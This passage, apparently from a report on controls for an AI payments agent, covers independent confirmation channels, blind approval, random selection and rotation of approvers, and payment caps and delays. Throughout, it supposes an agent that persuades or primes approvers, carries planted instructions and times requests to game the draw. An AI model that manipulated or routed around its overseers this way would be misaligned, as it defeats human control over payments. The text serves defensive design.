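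An NFA director told the inquiry that Bank of America announced after 2008 that it would no longer accept paper confirmations. RCM Alternatives argues that this outside pressure, rather than NFA's own initiative, led to electronic confirmation. NFA introduced it at Peregrine in 2012. Wasendorf had to authorise it, and the company that sells the service told Accounting Today (*Audit Confirmations Helped Unmask Peregrine Fraud*) that he resisted for months. He authorised it on July 8 and attempted suicide the next day. NFA then told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put its manager on a conference call. The manager said the account held about $5 million, whereas Peregrine had reported more than $190 million.

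The demand for electronic confirmation exposed Wasendorf, but NFA learned the true balance by phoning the bank, which it could have done years earlier. Previously it had written to an address on a forged letter. A company with a payments agent should therefore choose the phone number itself, and accept a correction only after contacting the supplier again. It should also be able to make the check without the agent's help, because the agent could delay it as Wasendorf did.

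The evidence for calling back comes from incidents like this one and from the calls that exposed Kerviel and Rusnak. Inquiries describe the calls that worked, so we can't learn from them how often a call would fail. A call might fail because the supplier's employee is the thief or confirms the wrong number out of haste.

After Peregrine, NFA proposed a rule that would let regulators view brokers' bank balances online at any time, without asking the broker or the bank. Software would compare the balances with the brokers' daily reports and flag material differences. A company could use a similar feed from its bank to check payments that have already gone out, but only if the agent can't write to it.

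### What the screen shows

In February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest theft of its kind. Bybit required at least three people to sign a transfer, but all of them used the same approval software, Safe{Wallet}. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the thieves altered what the signers saw, so the signers unknowingly authorised a different transaction.

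The thieves tricked a developer at Safe{Wallet}, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, so the attack could work even if every signer was careful and hard to persuade. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that someone added the malicious code two days before the theft, and that it activated only for transactions from Bybit and one other address. Testing the software with another customer's wallet would therefore not have exposed it. Having ten signers instead of three look at the same page would have added no protection unless one of them compared it with another source.

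The cryptocurrency exchange Drift lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026, in an attack that relied on approvals people had given long before anyone used them. Drift said in a statement, quoted in The Hacker News' *Drift loses $285 million* (2026), that the attack had not exploited any flaw in its programs. Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could approve an action. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, a law firm's analysis, says that the attackers induced two members to sign transactions that, without their realising it, handed over control of the platform.

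Transactions on Drift's network normally expire about 90 seconds after someone signs them. The attackers used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, and Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana* (2026) reports that they waited weeks before using the signatures. Crowell & Moring call the attack social engineering, while Fortune says it wasn't exactly that. It is therefore unclear how much the attackers relied on winning the members' trust, but they needed nothing from the other three.

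European Union payment law addresses part of this problem with a rule called "dynamic linking", which has applied since September 2019. A bank must show the customer the amount and payee of an online payment, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, so changing either one invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the information on the customer's screen from tampering.

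A company could apply the same rule to changes of bank details. Its software would tie each approval to the supplier's name, the full new account number and an expiry time. If the agent later altered one digit, the approval would become invalid. The approver would also need a display that the agent can't reach, such as a phone app that gets its data straight from the payment system. Bybit's loss shows why the display matters as much as the code. A cryptocurrency signature is already specific to one transaction, but Bybit's signers couldn't see which transaction they were signing.

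Dynamic linking also doesn't check whether the payee is the right one. Once a false account is in the supplier file, the approver's phone will display it accurately with every payment to that supplier. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before sending a euro transfer, and warn the payer of a mismatch. This catches some false accounts, but a thief can open one under a similar name. Business customers can also opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, as a company with many suppliers might well do.

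### Whom the approver can talk to

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call and saw what looked like the CFO and several colleagues. Hong Kong police later said everyone else on the call was fake. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

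The employee tried to check, but did so in a meeting the fraudsters had arranged. An agent that sends the invitations or passes messages between approvers could create the same false impression of agreement without faking anyone's face. Approvers should therefore contact each other through the company directory, and the agent should have no access to their discussion.

Honest colleagues can also mislead each other if they talk too soon. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before giving it. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, campaigns against making this compulsory, partly because of the 2021 study that found few checks to be independent. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney had followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The rules required an independent double check for 3,563 of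 the doses:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Made a "primed" check, in which one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Made an incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Even naming the drug that the second nurse is about to verify makes a check primed. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. They found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to analyse separately, so the study is evidence against primed checks rather than independent ones.

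When the rules let nurses choose which doses to double-check, the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they chose. They may have asked for help when they had a specific doubt. An approver should likewise be able to demand another check without justifying it.

Two randomised simulations tested double-checking more directly. In 2018 Douglass and colleagues assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient with sepsis, and planted two errors. According to *Independent Double Checks*, published by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%. Most pairs missed a wrong dose even with double-checking. Seven of 21 caught it (33%), compared with two of 22 using single checks (9%), a difference that could be due to chance.

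In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a trial led by Westbrook, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked medicines both alone and in independent pairs. Pairs caught 77.7% of the planted errors, and single nurses caught 66.3%. The pairs missed about 22%, but would have missed only about 11% if the two nurses had failed independently and each had missed as many errors as a nurse working alone.

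Part of the shortfall came from reduced effort. Nurses with under five years' experience detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Adding an independent check did not significantly improve their detection rate (73.0% alone, 67.0% in pairs), but experienced nurses improved from 63.2% alone to 82.5% in pairs. Westbrook's article says that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs, but this seems to describe each nurse individually, since the pairs together caught more errors.

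ISMP adds that even independent checkers often miss errors that come from something they both see, such as a confusing label. Similarly, three approvers who each review the same forged letter alone could all be fooled by it, so they need other evidence as well as separate reviews.

### Judging before hearing the agent

Writing down a judgment before hearing from the agent protects an approver from being primed by it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing an AI's findings were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. The method therefore encourages independence rather than accuracy, and some approvers will stick to a mistake that the agent could have corrected.

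Zana Buçinca and colleagues had more encouraging results in 2021. In their experiment with 199 people, participants relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were shown the advice with an explanation. However, participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best, so a company that uses them should expect complaints.

A similar argument supports hiding colleagues' answers. Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that when 144 students could see each other's estimates of facts such as crime figures, their estimates became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Seeing two earlier approvals on the screen could have the same effect on a third approver, even if the agent wrote nothing.

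None of these experiments involved an agent trying to get a harmful request approved, and the analysts in Anthropic's trial often gave up positions they had already taken.

### One change of bank details, step by step

Suppose an email arrives in which a supplier of machine parts announces a new bank account. The company could handle it like this:

1. The mail server stores a copy of the email that the agent can read but not change. The agent fills in a short form with the old and new account numbers, and the payment system blocks the new account for now.
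2. The purchasing employee takes the supplier's phone number from the signed contract and calls its accounts department. The employee has not seen the new account number. They ask whether the supplier has changed banks, have it read out the number, and type this into the approval software. If it doesn't match the form, the software refuses the request.
3. The accounts payable employee opens the stored email and the supplier's earlier letters, and looks for oddities such as a sender's address with one letter changed.
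4. The treasury employee asks the company's bank whether the name on the new account matches the supplier's.
5. Each of them records "approve", "refuse" or "unsure" with a reason, before seeing the agent's summary or the others' answers. The software then reveals everything and they can talk. Anyone who moves from "refuse" to "approve" has to name the new fact responsible, and a fourth employee verifies it.
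6. Each approves on a phone app that displays the supplier's name and the full account number. The approval covers only that account and expires after a day.
7. The company notifies the contacts it already had for the supplier and sends a small payment. Larger ones wait until the supplier confirms by phone that the money has arrived.

The purchasing employee asks for the number instead of reading it out, because it is easy to give a hurried yes to "Is it the account ending 4471?" *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, similarly recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only afterwards. Precise instructions help too. In a 2010 simulation that ISMP lists, nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that did not mention the patient's identity, and 80% with one that told them to verify it.

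The three employees do different jobs, which should keep them from slackening as much as the nurses did, since nobody else will phone the supplier if purchasing doesn't. Their separate checks also give a thief more than one obstacle. If an outsider has broken into the supplier's email, the phone call should expose the fraud. If the supplier's own bookkeeper is the thief and answers the phone, the bank's name check might still catch it.

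### The cost, and the temptation to skip it

In the Sydney study, the second nurse averaged 6.4 minutes per check. Across the hospital, this took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and cost A$2.7 million a year. The procedure for bank details would take longer. If each request needs 50 minutes of staff time (an invented figure), handling two a day would take under two hours, while applying the same procedure to 100 large payments a day would take 83 hours. ISMP recommends saving independent checks for the few tasks that most need them. A change of bank details is a good candidate because one false approval affects every later payment.

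Suppliers will sometimes have to wait, especially those in distant time zones. The company can keep paying the old account in the meantime. If the supplier has closed that account, the money will normally come back, which is inconvenient but much cheaper than sending it to a thief.

A bigger danger is that staff will keep signing but stop checking. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, found that nurses made primed checks to satisfy a rule requiring two signatures. They were short of time and often thought the second check was unnecessary. One said of a familiar dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver who has called the same supplier three times this year might feel the same way about a fourth call.

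Skipped calls quickly reduce the benefit. If the approver with the independent channel skips the call 30% of the time and relies on the agent's summary like the others, the chance of joint failure rises from about 0.4% to 1.2%. If the approver checked independently as rarely as the nurses did, it would return to about 3%. The risk is higher still if the agent can persuade the approver to skip the call specifically on harmful requests. The software should therefore require the approver to enter the number that the supplier read out, rather than tick a box marked "supplier called".

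Dropping other checks could free some of the time needed. Westbrook cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, the study found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths. Barcode scanners and other hospital safeguards may have made the second nurse redundant, so a company should find out what an approval catches before removing it.

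### When the agent has written the records

Checking the original documents does not help if the agent wrote those too. Roth told the Senate that Peregrine's ledgers and account reconciliations were false because they were based on forged bank records. An accountant could have compared the ledger with the bank statements every day and found that they matched.

The company's agent could cause the same problem without forging a letter. In March it might misread a fraudster's email and update a supplier's phone number, then in June submit a change of bank details. An approver who calls the number on file will reach the fraudster, who will confirm the account. A change of contact details therefore needs its own call to the old number. The company could also refuse to use a new number for confirming bank details until, say, 60 days have passed and the supplier has acknowledged a payment.

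For each record that the agent maintains, the company needs to find a copy that someone else made:

| Record the agent maintains | Copy outside its control |
|---|---|
| Supplier's phone number | Signed contract, or a backup from before the agent had access |
| Correspondence | The mail server's own archive |
| Payments sent | Statement that treasury downloads from the bank |
| Goods received | The carrier's delivery record, or a count by warehouse staff |
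| Notes of a phone call | The supplier's own account, through a new call |

Logs that nobody can edit show who changed a phone number and when, but they preserve the first entry even if it was false. A backup also doesn't help if the agent chooses which version the approver opens.

Some of the agent's claims, such as its opinion that a late payment would stop production, cannot be checked against an outside record. The approval form should label these as the agent's claims and keep them separate from confirmed facts. A company that has run an agent for a year may have no clean copy of its supplier file. It could rebuild one by contacting its largest suppliers, using details from public company registers, and asking each to confirm its phone number and bank account, starting with those whose details changed during that year.

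## Choosing approvers by random selection and rotation

In the procedure for changing bank details, the purchasing employee phones the supplier every time. An agent that knows this can spend weeks preparing that one person, for instance by occasionally mentioning that the supplier's accounts department never answers the phone. Random selection makes this harder. The company picks the approvers for each request at random, in a way the agent can neither predict nor influence, so the agent doesn't know whom to prepare. Rotation means replacing the people in a role on a schedule, including through compulsory leave. This ends long relationships and lets somebody new see old work.

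Neither method changes the evidence that approvers see, so a company would need them alongside independent channels.

### The arithmetic of a draw

Suppose the company trains 20 employees to approve large payments and draws two or three for each request. If the agent has already swayed *s* of the 20, the chance that everyone in the draw is swayed is:

- two approvers: *s*/20 × (*s* − 1)/19
- three approvers: *s*/20 × (*s* − 1)/19 × (*s* − 2)/18

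| Swayed, out of 20 | Both of two | All three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 24% | 11% |
| 15 | 55% | 40% |
| 18 | 81% | 72% |

An agent that has persuaded three permanent approvers succeeds every time. When three approvers are drawn at random from a pool of 20, an agent that has persuaded only three people will have all three selected about once in 1,140 requests, and it would need to persuade 17 for a better than even chance. Random selection therefore helps only until the agent has reached most of the pool, and reaching 17 people might take only 17 sets of messages.

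The table understates the risk because it assumes that everyone the agent hasn't swayed will refuse. If the agent has swayed five people and each of the other 15 independently consents to 10% of harmful requests, three approvers would all consent 2.7% of the time instead of 0.9%. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. Even at 0.9% per request, the chance that all three consent at least once in 20 requests is about 16%.

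The table also describes an agent that sways employees before the draw. But the bottom row applies to any forged letter good enough to fool 18 of the 20 employees, even if the agent has never spoken to them. Random selection therefore protects against an agent that has found a weak approver, but does little against a request that would convince almost anyone.

Drawing approvers at random also exposes more people to the agent. In a company of 20 employees with three permanent approvers, the agent deals with only those three. If the company draws three employees for each request and lets the agent talk to them, the agent will have dealt with about 16 of the 20 after ten requests. It would be better for the agent to submit its short form without learning who reads it.

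Small companies gain less from random selection. If only six people are qualified and the agent has swayed three of them, a random draw of three approvers will pick all three swayed people 5% of the time. If only one person in treasury can approve payments, that role can't be filled by random selection.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best field evidence on assigning checkers at random comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants there must send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the regulator changed this system for about half of 473 plants.

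The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, while the other plants reported paying about $480 on average. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

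Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the repeat visits found 59% above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants responded by polluting less. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement.

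Duflo and colleagues could not measure how much random assignment contributed, because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements has a reason to invent them, even if randomly assigned to the plant. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. A company that copied only the random assignment should therefore expect less than an 80% improvement.

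Random assignment mattered in Gujarat because plants could no longer choose lenient auditors, so auditors could no longer win business by being lenient. Surprise played little part, since auditors and plants arranged visits in advance. A payments agent that chooses where to send its requests can also select lenient approvers, perhaps without any dishonest aim. If it sends requests to whoever answers fastest, it may end up favouring the people who check least.

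The old system already had a form of rotation, since no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. False reporting was still widespread, probably because the plant chose the next auditor. In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment across the state. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the assignment software gives auditors and regulators no say in who audits a plant.

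### Customs inspectors in Madagascar

Assigning checkers by software also creates a new target for tampering. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, the customs computer was supposed to give each import declaration to the active inspector with the fewest pending cases, so that the brokers who submit declarations for importers could not choose their inspectors.

Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, tested whether the computer followed this rule. If it did, an inspector who handled 6% of all declarations would handle about 6% of each broker's. They found that inspectors and brokers who were paired far more often than expected accounted for 10% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017.

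These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to report fraud. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the port would have collected about 3% more tax without the scheme. They did not observe any bribes, but concluded that brokers had probably paid computer staff, the port manager or both. The manager could move a declaration to another inspector, and did so in 6% of cases.

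In November 2017 the head of customs handed the draw to an outside company, GasyNet, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. They returned about four months later. Computer staff had found a way to switch off the message notifying GasyNet of a new declaration, so 7% of declarations never entered the draw. These went disproportionately to inspectors who had previously been paired too often with the same brokers. GasyNet could identify the missing declarations by comparing its own list with the list of goods that had cleared customs.

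Chalendard and colleagues warn that this was not a clean experiment, because customs had also punished some inspectors and suspended the head of its computer department. But declarations that went through GasyNet's draw showed hardly any suspicious pairings, even after the scheme resumed, so the draw seems to have worked when it was used.

The inspectors most involved looked like good performers. They collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because the scheme brought them the most valuable declarations. Managers who judge approvers by the value of the payments they handle could make the same mistake.

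A company can run a similar test on its own draw. If a fair draw picks three of 20 approvers for each request, each approver should see about 15 of every 100 requests. The chance that a particular approver sees 30 or more is about one in 10,000. The company should run the test separately for each large supplier and each type of request, since a manipulated draw might affect only a few of these.

### Rules for the draw

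The experience of both places suggests most of the rules that a company would need:

1. The software makes the draw only after the agent has submitted the request and can no longer change it. An agent that knew the names beforehand could tailor the attachments to the people.
2. The draw runs on a system that neither the agent nor the staff who maintain the agent can alter. The agent doesn't learn the names before the approvers have recorded their decisions.
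3. Nobody chooses a replacement. If an approver is ill, the software draws again from the whole pool and records the reason.
4. A request that the agent withdraws or changes goes back to the same people. Otherwise an agent that had swayed five of the 20 could keep resubmitting until it drew three of them, which would take about 114 attempts on average.
5. The payment system rejects any request that is missing from the draw's records, and an employee outside the payments team compares the two lists every day.

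An agent could still influence the draw by choosing when to submit a request. If only five of the 20 approvers work on Friday evenings and the agent has swayed four of them, a draw of three will contain only swayed approvers 40% of the time. The company could prevent this by drawing at a fixed time each day from all 20 approvers and letting each request wait until the people drawn are back at work.

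### Hiding what each approver stands to lose

Selecting approvers at random hides who will decide. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes that employers also hide how much each checker would lose by lying. Its argument is about bribery and builds on Tirole's model of side deals.

Suppose a fraud would earn a wrongdoer $40,000, and an honest report would cost them $100,000. The employer discovers half of all false reports and then withholds the checker's bonus. A checker with an $80,000 bonus expects to lose $40,000 by lying, so a large enough bribe would use up the wrongdoer's whole gain. If the wrongdoer knows each checker's bonus, the employer has to offer every checker $80,000 to deter the fraud.

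Now suppose the employer secretly offers the $80,000 to 40% of checkers and nothing to the other 60%. The wrongdoer has to offer a bribe without knowing which kind of checker will receive it:

- A token bribe works on 60% of checkers, which leaves a gain of $40,000. The other 40% refuse and report the fraud, which leaves a loss of $60,000. The average result is zero.
- A bribe of $40,000 would win over almost anyone, but leaves no profit.

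Neither bribe is worth offering, and the average bonus falls from $80,000 to $32,000. These sums are invented, but the 60% saving matches Ortner and Chassang's formula for a scheme with two bonus levels, where the saving is one minus the ratio of the gain to the penalty. Their model works equally well if the employer varies how closely it rechecks each person's work instead of varying bonuses. They compare the idea to an undercover operation in New York City in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

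The scheme fails if checkers can prove to a wrongdoer what they stand to lose. It can also backfire if checkers' scruples vary and wrongdoers cannot see the differences. If most checkers have strong scruples and few would take a small bribe, lowering the stakes for some makes them easier to bribe, and this may outweigh the benefit of raising the stakes for others. Whether hidden incentives help therefore depends on facts an employer is unlikely to know.

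The argument does not apply to an approver whom the agent has fooled. That approver needs no bribe, so hiding the price from the agent doesn't help. Higher stakes or closer rechecking might make approvers more careful, but that is an ordinary incentive and would work just as well if it were public. The argument does apply when the agent needs a knowing partner. Even then, it assumes a wrongdoer that weighs gains against penalties, which may fit an outsider who controls the agent better than it fits the agent itself.

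Keeping the method of checking secret could help against deception. If the agent doesn't know whether an approver will check a bank change with the supplier, the bank or an old contract, it can't tell which check its story has to pass. This deters an agent less than it would a human forger, because an agent can easily prepare a story for every check. It works best if at least some of the possible checks use records that the agent can't alter.

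### How rotation changes what people report

Besides making side deals harder to enforce, rotation may lead people to report problems more honestly, because they expect a successor to find them.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found evidence of this at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer managed several business borrowers and rated their risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. Bank policy recommended handing each borrower to a different officer after three years. Officers had taken on their borrowers at different times, so the researchers could compare ratings made shortly before a likely handover with ratings made when none was due.

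During the first two years, the ratings became more optimistic and less informative. At the end of the second year, borrowers rated 2 were no more likely to default than borrowers rated 1, after adjusting for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a handover was imminent, the difference was 28 percentage points. Ratings also improved where the handover did not take place that year, so the prospect of a successor was enough to improve them. Ratings calculated by a computer from financial data did not show this pattern.

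The officers' careers suggest why. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. The damage was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the bad news instead. Successors faced no penalty for reporting it in their first six months.

An approver who accepted a new bank account in March and began to doubt it in May is in a similar position. Admitting the mistake is embarrassing, but less so than having a colleague find it in June. But an approver who never had doubts has nothing to admit. Hertzberg and colleagues found that new officers' ratings predicted defaults about as well as the departing officers' last ones. The benefit came from officers reporting what they already knew, so the study gives little reason to think that a successor would notice a deception the previous approver had missed.

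### Rotation and bribery

Bribery experiments isolate the effect of ending a relationship. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, had students in Bonn play 30 rounds of a game in which a "firm" could send money to an "official". The official then chose between an honest decision and one that helped the firm but cost everybody else in the session money. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings from the game.

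In an earlier experiment with the same game, each firm kept the same official throughout. When Abbink instead paired firms and officials at random in every round, the average bribe fell by 44% and the share of harmful decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, and officials were less inclined to return a favour to a stranger.

Later experiments broadly agree that rotation reduces corruption among officials, but differ on whether it reduces bribe offers. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers. In Germany, participants playing firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) tested officials who had committed to returning favours.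 Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

A new partner every few minutes is much more disruptive than a new colleague every three years, so the 44% is a poor guide to the size of the effect in an office. The customs data from Madagascar also suggest that rotation helps, since newly arrived inspectors handled a much smaller share of the suspicious declarations than established ones. All this evidence is about people who knowingly exchange favours. It supports rotation as a defence against an approver who knowingly colludes with the agent, and perhaps against one who has grown too friendly with the agent to refuse it.

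### Two weeks away from the job

Compulsory leave is a cheaper form of rotation. In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised banks to keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks each year. It reasoned that most embezzlers have to be continually present to hide their theft. During the leave, the bank should cut off the employee's remote access and stop colleagues from acting on the employee's instructions. Above all, someone else has to do the absent person's daily work, because irregularities are much less likely to be noticed if the work is left until the employee returns.

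The reasoning is plausible, but ACFE's figures can't show how much compulsory leave contributes.

For approvers, the useful part is the stand-in's work. A stand-in for the treasury employee could check ten of that employee's recent approvals against the original documents and phone the suppliers. This would provide new evidence, which a change of personnel alone does not.

### The loss of expertise

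The main objection to both methods is that they replace people who know the work with people who don't. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, accept that rotation disciplines employees who fear what a successor will find. But they argue that it can weaken effort when decisions depend on "soft" information that managers cannot verify, such as a judgement of someone's character. If a loan goes bad after a rotation, nobody can tell whether the old or the new officer was at fault, so both have less reason to work hard. Their loan data show that rotation can worsen performance.

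Approving a payment relies on both hard and soft information. A successor can check hard information, such as the account number on a signed contract, just as well as the previous approver. But when an approver moves on, the company loses soft information, such as their feeling that an email doesn't sound like the supplier's bookkeeper. Rotation should therefore do the least harm where approvers already have good independent records from the company.

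The company can roughly weigh the loss of skill from drawing approvers from a wider pool. Suppose three experienced permanent approvers each consent to 10% of harmful requests, people from the wider pool each consent to 20%, and their mistakes are independent. All three approvers would then consent to a harmful request 0.1% of the time with the experienced group and 0.8% with the wider pool. On these invented figures, the random draw is still safer if there is more than about a 0.7% chance that the agent has already swayed all three permanent approvers and has not yet reached the wider pool.

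A company could combine expertise with random selection by keeping one specialist on every request and drawing two more approvers at random from the other 19. If the agent had swayed the specialist and five of the others, all three approvers would be swayed on 5.8% of requests. The company could also stagger rotation so that only one experienced person leaves at a time. Abbink notes that his experiment left out the costs of rotation, including training and the higher pay that more versatile staff might need.

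### Rotating the agent

The Federal Reserve's reasoning about absence applies better to the payments agent than to the people who approve its payments, because an agent that is always present can keep a false bank account hidden by answering the supplier's complaints. The company could suspend the agent for two weeks a year and have employees read the supplier mailbox, match the invoices and answer the phone. If that is too much work, employees could take over 20 randomly chosen suppliers at a time and block the agent's access to those suppliers' accounts. This would also show whether employees can still do the work themselves.

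Replacing the agent with a new copy of the same model achieves much less. A new loan officer in Argentina had a separate reputation and different judgement from their predecessor. A new copy of a model has the same training and tendencies, so it will probably accept an ambiguous email for the same reasons. It may also inherit its predecessor's notes, including any false phone number or planted instruction. Approvers see the same name on the screen and are likely to trust the new copy as much as the old one.

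Starting the agent afresh in a new conversation removes an outsider's instructions if they survive only in the current one. The company would also have to delete the agent's saved notes or rebuild them from original records.

Handing the work to a different system comes closer to real rotation. The company could give another developer's model six months of bank changes and the original emails, but none of the first agent's summaries or conclusions. An employee would look at the file wherever the two systems disagree. The second system might reveal that the first had treated a one-letter difference in a company name as a typing error, or had counted a supplier's automatic reply as confirmation. It might also find a complaint that the first agent had answered without telling anyone.

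Agreement between the two systems would be weaker evidence. Both would accept a good enough forgery in the files, and models from different developers may share some errors because they learn from similar material. Employees should therefore phone a few suppliers whose files neither system questioned, as well as those where the two disagreed. The second system will also raise false alarms and may be worse at the job, so the company can have it review past work for a while without letting it make payments.

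The Argentine result leaves open whether an AI agent would also report more problems if it expected a different system to take over, since an agent has no career to protect and none of these studies tested one. Asking takes little effort, so before a handover the company could still have the outgoing agent list every payment it considers doubtful, then compare the list with what the incoming system finds. The incoming system should finish its own review of the original records before it sees the list, because a handover note could pass on the first agent's mistakes.

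## Adding limits, refusals and reports that do not need agreement

Independent channels and random draws make it harder for an agent to sway everyone who has to approve a request, but it will sometimes succeed. A forged letter that would fool 18 of 20 employees will usually fool three of them chosen at random. The company can limit the damage with rules that its payment system enforces whatever the approvers decide.

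### Caps on amount and rate

The simplest rule is a cap on the size of each payment. By itself it achieves little, because an agent can split $90,000 into ten payments of $9,000, so the system also has to keep running totals. A total for each supplier catches the ten payments if they all go to one supplier, but not if they go to ten. A total for all payments of the same kind catches them in either case.

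If the cap applies to each calendar day, an agent can use Monday's allowance just before midnight and Tuesday's just after. A rolling window prevents this by counting everything sent in the previous 24 hours. *datasette-llm-limits 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026), an add-on for the data-publishing tool Datasette, uses a rolling window. Its sample settings let each user spend $1 on AI in any 24 hours, and an administrator can set a global limit instead. A global limit is safer against agents, because ten copies of an agent with separate accounts could spend $10 under a $1 limit per user.

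Even a rolling cap only controls how fast money leaves. At $40,000 a day, a fraud that nobody notices for 30 days could take $1.2 million. To limit the total, the company needs an allowance that refills only after someone outside the agent's reach has checked the earlier payments.

Suppose the company treats every new or changed bank account as unverified until an internal auditor has confirmed it directly with the supplier. The auditor is not an approver and has no contact with the agent. The payment system then applies four limits, with invented sums:

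| Payments to unverified accounts | Limit | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Any one payment | $5,000 | A single large theft |
| Any one account in total | $15,000 | Splitting a large payment into small ones |
| All such accounts in any 24 hours | $40,000 | A burst of payments to many accounts |
| All such accounts in total | $120,000 | A slow theft over many weeks |

Verifying a genuine account frees its share of the $120,000 limit, but money sent to a false account keeps counting against the limit. So even if the agent persuades every approver every time, the company can lose at most $120,000 to false accounts. To take that much, the agent would need at least eight false accounts and 24 payments, spread over at least 48 hours.

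Legitimate payments should fit within these limits. If two suppliers change banks each day and the auditor takes three days to verify each new account, about six accounts will be unverified at any time. Together they could receive at most $90,000. A supplier with a larger invoice would have to wait for the auditor to verify its account before receiving the rest.

The $120,000 limit does not cover payments to verified accounts. The agent could still pay a genuine supplier twice, or help a dishonest one with padded invoices. If the company makes 100 large payments a day, averaging $20,000, any cap on all of them would have to exceed $2 million a day, which is too high to prevent much. Caps work best on actions that are rare in honest business but necessary for fraud. The guarantee also depends on the auditor, who could make a mistake on the phone.

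### Waiting periods and staged payments

A waiting period gives people time to object. The payment system could hold each payment to a changed account for three working days after the last approval, and notify the supplier's old contact as soon as the wait begins. If there is an independent 30% chance each day (an invented figure) that somebody spots a false account, a one-day wait would stop 30% of thefts and a three-day wait would stop 66%. But if nobody outside the company hears about the payment, or if the agent sends the notice, the wait may only postpone the loss.

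A wait that nobody can shorten also makes false urgency useless. The agent can still tell the treasury employee that the factory is about to run out of parts, but the employee can't speed up the payment.

The company should also take the steps it can reverse before those it can't. It can easily restore an old account number in the supplier file, but a thief may move stolen money on within hours. A small test payment limits the loss to $5,000 if, for example, the company sends that much of a $100,000 invoice first and it never arrives. Similarly, an agent updating 300 supplier records could change ten and wait for someone to check them before continuing.

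KPMG also recommends "circuit-breakers", which stop an agent automatically when something goes wrong, but does not suggest what should trigger them. This company might stop the agent whenever a bank returns a payment, a supplier says its money hasn't arrived, or approvers refuse three requests in one day.

### Who can change the limits

If the finance director can raise a cap alone, an agent only has to persuade that one person. This brings back management override, often for a respectable reason, such as needing to pay $300,000 to an important supplier that has just changed banks.

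The company could require two people who don't work with the agent, such as the head of internal audit and a board member, to approve any increase in the agent's limits. The increase could take effect after a week and expire after a month, while any employee could lower a limit immediately. If the company's bank also enforces some of the limits, nobody inside the company can quietly switch those limits off.

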